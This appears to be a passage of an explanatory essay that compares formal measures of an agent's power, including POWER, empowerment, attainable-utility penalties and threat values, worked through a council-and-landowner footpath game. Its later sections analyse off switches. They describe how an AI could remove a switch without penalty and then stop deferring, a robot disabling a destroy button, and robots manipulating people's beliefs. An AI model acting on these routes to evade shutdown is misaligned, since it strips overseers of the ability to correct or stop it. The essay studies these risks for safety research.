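Suppose we draw the reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With *n* such states to choose from, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each new option adds less than the one before.

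Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of two. If a reward function makes going left optimal, swapping the left state's reward with that of a state on the right produces one that makes going right optimal. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many of the rearranged reward functions as going left. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost reaches one ending, while a player who survives can still reach many. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

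The option that increases POWER is sometimes a worse choice for most goals. Turner imagined someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and can spend an extra step on an upgrade that adds that place. The upgrade slightly increases their control over the future, but for most goals they would do better to teleport immediately.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later extended the results to agents that do not choose optimally. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combined the work on the penalty and on POWER. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the idea that power is useful for so many goals that advanced AI should be expected to seek it. Turner now warns, in a note on his website, that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a trained system's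 goal. In his view, rewards shape a system during training, but the system need not end up with reward as its goal.

These objections concern what AI systems will want. POWER could still be a good measure of what an agent can do, but in the original definition other agents are part of the environment. Turner, Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand when an agent that seeks POWER takes power from others.

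### POWER with several players

Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner extended the definition to games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). Their example is a team project, in which how well you can do depends on your teammates. They hold everyone else's strategies fixed, find the best reward you could get for each goal you might have, and average over the goals. If σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies and *f*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, σ₋ᵢ) is player *i*'s expected reward from action *a* when its goal is *t*, then

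POWER(*i*, σ) = average over *t* of [max over *a* of *f*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, σ₋ᵢ)].

They proved a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number *c*. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only if they are in a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. A player's best possible reward against the others' strategies is at least the reward it actually expects, so

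Σᵢ POWER(*i*, σ) ≥ Σᵢ (player *i*'s expected reward under σ) = *c*.

The two sides are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

In chess, for example, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so *c* is 0. Two beginners may each play so badly that the other could win with the right moves. Each then has a POWER of 1, and the total is 2. If both play perfectly, the total is 0. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this measure gives people more collective power the worse they play. Turner replied that the result describes something real, because players who make fewer mistakes leave others fewer chances to exploit them.

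In Stavrianos's summary, improving your play lowers your opponents' POWER but does not raise your own. The formula for a player's POWER leaves out that player's own strategy and holds the opponents' strategies fixed. It therefore does not register the benefit of a threat such as the council's plan to sue, which can help the council only by changing the landowner's strategy.

The constant-sum theorem also doesn't cover the games in which credibility is hardest to establish. In a two-player constant-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains, so a response that hurts the other player more is always better for the player making it. A threat to choose that response can't be empty. The footpath game is not constant-sum, because the two payoffs add up to 4 if the path stays open, 2 if the fence stands, and, if there is a lawsuit, 1 in the credible version and −1 in the empty one.

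### The council's POWER and the landowner's

To apply the definition to the footpath game, we let the council choose a plan to sue or yield, and hold the landowner's equilibrium choice fixed. We then draw a reward between 0 and 1 for each ending and average over the draws. We calculate the landowner's POWER the same way, holding the council's plan fixed.

| | Credible | Empty | No-response |
|---|---|---|---|
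| Council's POWER | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Landowner's POWER | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Council's actual payoff | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Landowner's actual payoff | 1 | 2 | 2 |

As in the option count, the council can reach two endings in the empty version and only one in each of the others. Its POWER is therefore 2/3 in the empty version and 1/2 in the others. POWER ranks the versions in the same order as empowerment does, with the council scoring highest in the one where it fails to get its way.

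This order depends partly on treating the three endings as equally likely to be valuable. Turner, Smith and colleagues noted that POWER depends on the choice of reward functions. Suppose that in a fraction *w* of cases the council's goal assigns 1 to an open path and 0 to anything else, and that in the remaining cases its goal is random as before. Its POWER is then *w* + (1 − *w*)/2 in the credible version and 2(1 − *w*)/3 in the empty one, so the credible version scores higher when *w* is above one seventh. But with the neighbor who prefers an open path, the council would get the same score as in the credible version even without the right to sue, so this change brings back the problem of luck.

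Averaging over goals also hides the threat's harm to the landowner. They can choose between two endings in every version, so their POWER is always 2/3. The credible threat replaces an undisturbed fence with a lawsuit, which is the better outcome under half of the random goals. Under those goals the landowner loses nothing and may gain, which cancels the losses under the other half. The actual landowner ranks the lawsuit last, so the threat lowers their payoff from 2 to 1.

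Turner described a kind of power that the definition leaves out. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver is convinced that the other will tear off his steering wheel, Turner wrote, the first will swerve and the second will benefit greatly. He called this problem intriguing but out of scope, because he and Stavrianos wanted to study competition over resources.

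With random rewards, a driver who can still steer has a POWER of 2/3, because their two actions lead to different endings whatever the other driver does. A driver without a steering wheel has only one possible ending and a POWER of 1/2. Similarly, the council in the empty version has a POWER of 2/3 if it declines to deposit Schelling's bond and 1/2 if it makes the deposit, so the deposit lowers both POWER and empowerment.

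Before settling on the published definition, Turner considered measuring what a player could achieve if everyone else tried their best to stop them. He decided this "wasn't quite right", but it would have registered the council's right to sue. Suppose the landowner always does whatever is worst for the council's goal. The council then gets either its reward for an open path or the larger of its rewards for the other two endings, whichever is lower. This averages 5/12. Without the right to sue, the council gets the lower of two randomly drawn rewards, which averages 1/3.

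The landowner's score on this measure also falls, from 2/3 to 7/12, when the council gains the right to sue. But like alpha power, the measure uses only the game form, so it gives the credible and empty versions the same scores.

### The penalty for acquiring a threat

The penalty does better than POWER when the council acquires its threat during the game. Suppose the council starts without a right to sue, in which case the landowner would put up a fence. Before the landowner decides, the council can obtain the right or do nothing. The same random rewards serve as the council's auxiliary goals, and we average the penalty over them instead of summing it. The landowner responds to the council's actual payoffs, so the response is the same for every auxiliary goal.

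In the empty version, the landowner still puts up the fence, and the council gains only the option of a lawsuit. For goals that reward a lawsuit more than a fence, this option raises attainable utility by the difference between the two rewards. It changes nothing for other goals, so the average change is 1/6. In the credible version, the landowner complies, and every goal gets its reward for an open path instead of a fence. The average difference between two independent draws is 1/3, so the penalty is twice as large as in the empty version.

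POWER stays at 1/2 in the credible version because gains for some goals cancel losses for others. The penalty averages the size of the change for each goal, so nothing cancels. The same step would reveal the landowner's loss. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan pointed out that a broken vase matters because people lose it, although the penalty measures only what the robot can do. Turner answered that a human's available actions are hard to specify. We can specify them in the footpath game, where the average size of the change in the landowner's attainable utility is 1/6 when the council acquires a credible threat and 0 when it acquires an empty one.

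But the penalty applies only to actions that change something. The table shows the average penalty for several things the council might do.

| Council's action | Credible | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire the right to sue | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Keep a right it has held from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Give up that right | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Sue over a fence that is already up | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The penalty is zero for a council that has always had a credible threat, even though the landowner complies only because of the threat. Giving up the threat incurs the same penalty as acquiring it, because the landowner's behavior changes in both cases. The penalty would also be 1/3 if the council persuaded or paid the landowner to keep the path open, because it measures a change in what the council could achieve, whether or not a threat produced it.

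The penalty for suing can make a credible threat empty. The average auxiliary reward after doing nothing is 1/2, so the scaled penalty for suing is λ × (1/3)/(1/2), or 2λ/3. In the credible version, suing is worth 1 more to the council than yielding, so the council would no longer sue if λ were above 1.5. A landowner who knew this would put up a fence. The council would still sue at 0.67, the default λ in the grid-world experiments. In those experiments, where reaching the goal was also worth 1, raising λ above 1 stopped the robots from ever finishing their task.

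This effect depends on the punishment being an action. Suppose the council clears the landowner's drains every winter and threatens to stop if a fence goes up. Carrying out that threat means doing nothing, so the penalty for it is 0 at any value of λ.

### An AI that learns against a fixed human

A game may have several Nash equilibria, so a measure that uses equilibrium strategies may not give a single answer. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in the series *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, avoided this by having a human and an AI learn one after the other. The human first learns the best policy for each of many possible goals while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policies, and the AI learns the best policy against them for each of its own goals. The human's POWER is the average reward that the frozen policies earn once the trained AI is present,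 even though they may no longer be the best. The AI's POWER is the average reward that its policies earn against the frozen human policies.

In one experiment, two agents moved around a 3 × 3 grid. They could stand on the same square, so neither could block the other, and there were 81 possible combinations of positions. Each agent's reward depended on both positions. When the agents had identical goals, the combinations that gave one more POWER also gave the other more. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their POWER across the combinations was about −0.5. This correlation rose to zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. Harris concludes that agents without conflicting goals still tend to compete over useful positions, at least in the settings studied.

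The order of learning determines whose threats can work. Suppose the council is the AI and the landowner is a human who learned to put up a fence before the AI was trained. The landowner's policy is now frozen, so they never learn of the AI's plan to sue and put up the fence even in the credible version. The AI sues and gets 1 instead of 3, and the landowner gets 0. With random goals, the AI council's POWER is 2/3 in both the credible and the empty version, because it always faces a fence and can choose what to do about it.

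(In Harris and Suo's setup, the untrained AI would sue half the time, which would leave a landowner with these payoffs exactly indifferent between complying and defying. But whatever the landowner learned, it could not depend on what the trained AI would do.)

Suppose the council is the human and the landowner is the AI. While the untrained AI moves at random, the human sometimes faces a fence and learns, in the version where the threat is credible, that suing is better than yielding. The AI then trains against a human who would sue and learns to comply, so the human gets a payoff of 3 without suing again.

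The human council's POWER reflects this. Suppose the AI landowner keeps its actual payoffs while the council's goals are random. For half of those goals, the council prefers a lawsuit to an undisturbed fence and would sue, so the AI complies and the council gets 1/2 on average. For the other half, the council would yield, so the AI puts up a fence and the council gets 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Its POWER is therefore 7/12, compared with 1/2 if it has no right to sue. Because POWER averages over the council's goals, the credible and empty versions still get the same score.

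This method can therefore register a human's unplayed response to an AI, but not an AI's unplayed response to a human. Harris and Suo chose this order because they expect powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison. They consider the model useful for that limiting case, but less so for the period before it. For example, the model rules out a landowner taking down the fence after hearing that the AI council had sued the neighbors.

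## Can an AI measure of power be made to register unplayed responses?

In Harris and Suo's experiments, a human's unplayed response could raise the human's POWER because the AI learned its policy afterwards and could react to it. We might repair the other measures in the same way, by letting one player react to whatever we vary about the other. In the footpath game, we could vary the council's plans, goals or values.

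### Plans instead of actions

Empowerment misses the credible threat because it varies the council's action only after the landowner has moved. It would register the threat if the channel's input were instead the council's whole plan for dealing with a fence, and the landowner learned the plan before deciding whether to build. The landowner would leave the path open if the council planned to sue, and would build the fence if it planned to yield. These two plans would lead to distinguishable outcomes, so the council's empowerment would be log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Without the right to sue, the council would have only one plan, and its empowerment would be 0 bits.

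The score depends on how well landowners know the council's plan. If they act on a rumor that is right nine times out of ten, the council's empowerment is about 0.77 bits. When the rumor is wrong, some landowners put up a fence and face a lawsuit, while others comply with a council that would have yielded. If the rumor is right only half the time, empowerment falls to 0.5 bits, the same as when landowners put up fences at random.

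This repair registers that the response exists, but it also gives the council 1 bit in the empty version, where the council would not want to carry out a plan to sue. The calculation in effect treats every plan as binding, and the landowner already believes whatever the council plans, so Schelling's bond would add nothing to the council's influence over the path.

We could try to exclude empty threats by allowing only plans that the council would want to carry out. That leaves only the plan to sue in the credible version and the plan to yield in the empty one. With a single plan available, the council's empowerment is 0 bits in every version. Empowerment measures a range of alternatives, whereas the council's threat is credible because it would do only one thing.

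### A new equilibrium for every goal

POWER can be repaired in a similar way, by working out the landowner's best reply separately for each goal the council might have. The landowner keeps their actual payoffs and knows the council's goal. As with Harris and Suo's human council, this gives 7/12 if the council has the right to sue and 1/2 if it does not.

The table breaks these averages down by how the council ranks the three endings. When the rewards are three random draws between 0 and 1, the highest is 3/4 on average, the middle one 1/2 and the lowest 1/4.

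| Council's ranking, best to worst | With the right to sue | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open path, lawsuit, fence (credible version) | 3/4 | 1/4 | +1/2 |
| Lawsuit, open path, fence | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| Lawsuit, fence, open path | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Open path, fence, lawsuit (empty version) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fence, open path, lawsuit | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Fence, lawsuit, open path | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
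| Average | 7/12 | 1/2 | +1/12 |

The right to sue matters only under the three rankings in which the council would use it. Under one of these, the right leaves the council worse off. If the council ranks a lawsuit first and an open path last, the threat of a lawsuit deters the landowner from putting up a fence, which the council would have preferred to the open path.

The average still doesn't show whether the threat is credible, but the individual rows do. If we use only the council's actual ranking, the right to sue is worth 1/2 in the credible version and 0 in the empty one. It is also worth 0 against the neighbor who prefers an open path anyway, since the council then gets 3/4 with or without the right. This difference therefore passes both tests and does not count luck as power.

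But the calculation now requires both players' rankings of the endings, which averaging over goals was meant to avoid. Even the version that averages over the council's goals requires the landowner's ranking. Recomputing equilibria also takes more work as games grow. Three endings can be ranked in six ways, and ten can be ranked in 3,628,800. A program could sample some of these rankings, but it would still have to solve the game for each one sampled.

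A game may also have several equilibria for the same goal. With an endless series of landowners, the council in the empty version gets 3 a year in one equilibrium and 0 in another. Recomputing the equilibrium doesn't determine which number measures the council's power, so the analyst needs evidence about what the landowners expect.

### Values that work through actions

Max Harms, who works on AI safety, took a different approach in 2024. He was trying to define corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and he wanted to measure how far a person's values shape the world through that person's actions. His formula can be written as

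power = E[*v*(*d*(*v*′, *a*(*v*)))] − E[*v*(*d*(*v*′, *a*(*v*′)))].

Here *v* and *v*′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A person with values *v* takes action *a*(*v*), and *d*(*v*′, *a*) is the outcome when the world responds to action *a* and to anything else that reveals the values *v*′. Both terms score the outcome by *v*. Their difference is what a person gains when their action reflects their own values instead of someone else's.

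Harms's example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and who orders her favorite 90% of the time. Her power is about 31 if her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, and about 57 if they always do. But if they ignore her orders and read her preferences from her face, her power is 0, even though she always gets pizza. Her action then makes no difference, so the two terms of the formula are equal.

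The council's score depends on how the landowner forms expectations about the council. The table again uses random values between 0 and 1 for the three endings.

| What the landowner's expectation depends on | Credible | Empty | No-response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing we vary (it is fixed and correct) | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| The council's values | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| An announced plan, which the council keeps | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

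With fixed expectations, the formula ranks the versions in the same wrong order as empowerment does. In the second row, the council's score reflects its right to sue. The 1/12 comes from landowners who put up a fence because they expect the council to yield, which lets the council choose between suing and yielding according to its own values. Deterrence adds nothing to the score, because a landowner who sees values that would lead to a lawsuit complies, and the council's action then has no effect.

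Harms leaves out influence that bypasses a person's actions so that the queen gets no credit for what her servants do unasked. The council in the credible version also gets its way without acting, but if it could no longer sue, the landowner would put up a fence, whereas the servants would still bring the queen pizza if she could no longer give orders. A measure could therefore give the queen no power and the council some by checking whether the outcome depends on a response being available.

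We could also let the landowner react to the same values that we use to score the outcome. Suppose the council's score is what it gets with its actual preferences, minus what it would get on average if its values were random and the landowner knew them. Half of those random councils would be willing to sue, which would lead to an open path, worth 3 to the actual council. The other half would get a fence, worth 0. The average is 1.5, so the council scores 1.5 in the credible version and −1.5 in the empty version, where it does worse because the landowner knows it is reluctant to sue. Without a right to sue, every council would get a fence, so the score is 0.

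This preference-sensitivity measure resembles the numerator of Görlach and Motz's formula, but replaces the council's preferences with random ones instead of the landowner's. It distinguishes all three versions, but again requires the council's actual payoffs.

Harms withdrew his formula a year after publishing it because of its minus sign. The first term describes people who ask for something other than what they value, and the second, which is subtracted, describes people whose requests match their values. An AI that maximized the difference could raise its score by making the second case worse.

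Suppose each possible person values one of a thousand dishes at 1, the other dishes at 0 and poison at −1. An AI that always serves what people ask for gives them a power of about 1. Suppose instead that the AI can tell what people value, and serves poison whenever they ask for their favorite dish. The first term hardly changes, because two random people seldom share a favorite, but the second falls to −1, so measured power rises to about 2. Real people usually ask for what they like, so this AI would nearly always serve poison, and its high score reflects obedience in cases that almost never occur. Harms considered several patches but concluded that the formula should serve only as a cautionary tale.

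### A metric based on what people can achieve

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric has no such subtraction. It gives a person's power in state *s* as

*W*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *V*(*s*, *g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the person's possible goals *g*, and *V*(*s*, *g*) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if they pursued it. Someone who can choose among *k* goals and be sure of reaching the chosen one has log₂ *k* bits of power. The exponent ζ, which they set at 2, favors reliable control. Two certain outcomes to choose from give 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which together can lead to four outcomes, gives 0. The score is negative for people with very little control.

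Heitzig and Potham tested the metric in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. Unlike a threat, which works only through what people expect, the locked door is an obstacle whatever the person believes.

The metric treats expectations about the robot differently from expectations about other people. For the robot, it uses the worst-case assumption that people expect the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that people really think this way.

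Suppose the council is a robot, the landowner is a person, and the landowner's possible goals are the three endings. If the robot has not ruled out either response, a landowner who wants an undisturbed fence expects a lawsuit, and one who wants a lawsuit expects the robot to yield. Neither sees a way to succeed, so in the model both choose at random. The one whose goal matches the response the robot would actually make succeeds half the time, and the other never does. A landowner who wants an open path always gets it. The landowner's power is therefore log₂(1² + (½)²), or about 0.32 bits.

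The landowner's power is the same whether the robot would sue or yield, but it would be 1 bit if the robot had no right to sue. The worst-case assumption therefore counts every threat that the robot has not ruled out, including empty ones. The landowner's power rises to 1 bit if the robot publicly commits to yield. It also rises to 1 bit if the robot publicly commits to sue, because the landowner can then choose between an open path and a lawsuit. Given both players' actual payoffs, the landowner would get 2 if the robot committed to yield and 1 if it committed to sue.

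*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from explicit axioms but without the worst-case step. It instead starts from a supplied model of how people with a given goal behave. People in this model can adapt to the robot's past actions but not to its policy, which they cannot observe.

With this change, the newer metric no longer registers the robot's right to sue in the footpath game under the assumptions Heitzig and Potham use to analyze commitments. They assume a perfectly rational person who gives some probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out. A landowner like this puts up a fence if they want it left undisturbed, hoping the robot will yield, and also if they want a lawsuit. The landowner can therefore achieve two of the three goals whether the robot would sue, would yield or has no right to sue, so their power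 is 1 bit in every case. A modeller could make the right to sue affect the metric again by assuming more pessimistic landowners, but the result would then come from the model of human behavior.

The roles can also be reversed, with the robot as the landowner and a human council. As with empowerment, an open path then gives the council 0 bits of power and a fence gives it 1 bit, because the council can choose whether to sue only if there is a fence. A robot trying to increase the council's power would therefore tend to put up a fence, even though the council wants an open path.

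When both players are people, the 2025 metric gives each fixed beliefs about what the other will do. These beliefs can include a threat, whether credible or empty, but they do not change just because the other person's plans do. If both players' goals are random, the scores are the same whether the landowner is certain that the council would sue or certain that it would yield.

| | Council's power | Landowner's power |
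|---|---|---|
| Council may sue | −0.42 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Council may not sue | −1 bit | 1 bit |

The metric registers the right to sue in both players' scores, but not the right's effect on compliance. A landowner with random goals is as likely to want a lawsuit as an undisturbed fence, so expecting a lawsuit encourages as many fences as it prevents. Because Heitzig and Potham's robot gives extra weight to people with little power, it would prefer the council to have the right to sue, whether or not the actual council would ever want to use it.

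A robot that treats beliefs as part of people's power may have a reason to manipulate those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham warn that it might give people false beliefs about each other if accurate ones would make their goals harder to achieve. They suggest penalizing the gap between what people expect of each other and what they actually do. This would discourage a robot from spreading an empty threat. They leave people's power over one another to future work, which they say should combine game theory with evidence about how people behave.

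### Threat values from one state to the next

Threat values already depend on what each player could do to the other. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) extends them to stochastic games, in which actions can change the state and so affect what players can do later. The players can pay each other, and the method calculates how much each should receive for cooperating.

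The method pits every possible coalition against all the other players. The coalition tries to maximize its total reward minus theirs, and they try to minimize that difference. With two players, the earlier formula for threat values applies separately in each state, including states that cooperative play never reaches. The table gives the council's value before the landowner decides and after a fence has gone up.

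| Version | Before the landowner decides | Once a fence is up |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Empty | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| No-response | 1 | 0 |

Once the fence is up, the players earn most together if the council does not sue. The landowner would pay the council 1.5 not to sue if the threat is credible and 0.5 if it is empty. The council can collect the 0.5 even though it would not want to sue, because threats are binding here too.

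One of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows how a threat to withhold help can affect payments. Three players are trying to leave a room, and two must hold a lever for the door to open. The player at the door gets 10, and each player holding the lever loses 1. The total is 8, and because the players are interchangeable, each one's value is 8/3, or about 2.67. The player who leaves therefore pays each of the others about 3.67. These payments reflect what would happen if someone refused to hold the lever, even though nobody does.

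Chen and colleagues study two methods of extending threats to later states, which always agree for two players but can differ for three or more. HS-S uses what each coalition could do over the whole future, while Coco-S uses one step of play and then the players' own future values. In a game where three players cross a grid without colliding, player B starts closest to her goal, so the others pay her to let them reach theirs. These payments total 64 under HS-S and about 88 under Coco-S.

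This approach avoids choosing among equilibria because HS-S always gives a single answer. Chen and colleagues prove that Coco-S also gives a single answer in games with two players, and in games with three players and two states. In cases with up to four players and eight states, they numerically checked a condition that guarantees a single answer. A standard method for finding equilibria failed to converge in most of their test games.

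The number of coalitions still grows quickly, from 4,095 with 12 players to more than a billion with 30. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the values from a random sample of coalitions. In a 12-player game, using 3,000 draws made the calculation substantially faster with relatively small errors. But the main experiments used a known model of the game and every player's rewards, so they did not test whether an AI could infer a threat from watching people who never carry it out. The values also still count empty threats.

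### An off switch that nobody presses

An off switch can work like the council's lawsuit. Suppose an AI would rather follow its own plan than a person's instructions, but it defers because the person would otherwise switch it off. The AI is in the landowner's position and the person is in the council's, with the payoffs of the credible version. The AI always defers, so the person never presses the switch.

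The table compares the person's scores with and without the switch, assuming the switch can be used only after the AI has stopped deferring.

| Measure of the person's power | With the switch | Without the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, AI's policy frozen | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER, AI's policy frozen | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment over plans the AI knows | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| POWER, equilibrium recomputed for each goal | 7/12 | 1/2 |
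| Threat value | 2.5 | 1 |
| Person's payoff once the AI has adapted | 3 | 0 |

If we freeze the AI's policy at deference, removing the switch does not reduce the person's measured power. An AI penalized only for reducing this measured power could therefore remove the switch without penalty and then stop deferring. This is an inference from the footpath game, and researchers have not demonstrated it in a trained system. It also assumes that the AI defers only because of the switch; otherwise, removing the switch would not change its behavior.

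Many real switches can be used at any time, so the person could also switch off an AI that is deferring. Even a measure with a frozen policy would then register the loss of this option. Heitzig and Potham model such a switch by treating "paused" and "not paused" as possible goals, so a working pause button adds 1 bit to a person's power whether or not the person uses it. A button that destroys the AI adds another bit.

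In their analysis, the robot usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help, but leaves the pause button working. In one simulation, where its help raised the person's power from 90 to 100 bits, the robot left the pause button working only if it expected the person to press it on fewer than about one in 11 opportunities.

The extra bit measures the person's option to pause the robot, not the button's influence on how the robot behaves. It would be the same whether the robot deferred only because of the button or would defer without it. A lamp that the person could turn on and off would also add 1 bit. A robot that replaced the pause button with a lamp would leave the person with at least as much measured power, because the lamp could never interrupt the robot's help.

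The Off-Switch Game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, gives an AI a different reason to defer. The robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 4 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting immediately is worth 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and presses the switch only when the action would be harmful, waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, so the robot waits.

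In this game, the person's decision gives the robot useful information. The person presses the switch 40% of the time, so the switch's effect appears in the record of play. Even if the robot's policy is fixed at waiting, the person can choose between two outcomes and so has 1 bit of empowerment. Removing the switch reduces this to 0. The measures can therefore register an off switch used as a source of information, although they miss one used as a threat.

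But this reason to wait disappears if the robot becomes certain what the person wants. If it knows that the action is worth 4, waiting gains nothing. If it also thinks the person would press the switch by mistake 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.6, so it would rather act immediately. An AI in this position might still defer if it expected the person to switch it off for acting without permission. The switch would then be an unplayed threat again, and a measure that held the AI's policy fixed would miss the switch's influence.

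A later approach is to value access to the switch for its own sake. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* divides an AI's objective into five parts: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The low-impact part extends the attainable-utility penalty. The parts are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for a loss on a more important part. The AI therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone even if its measure of human power registers no loss when the switch is removed. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the Off-Switch Game with incomplete information, and extends the guarantees to games with several steps. This approach protects a switch that the designers have identified, but protecting an unplayed response they had not thought of would still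 require a measure that could register it.
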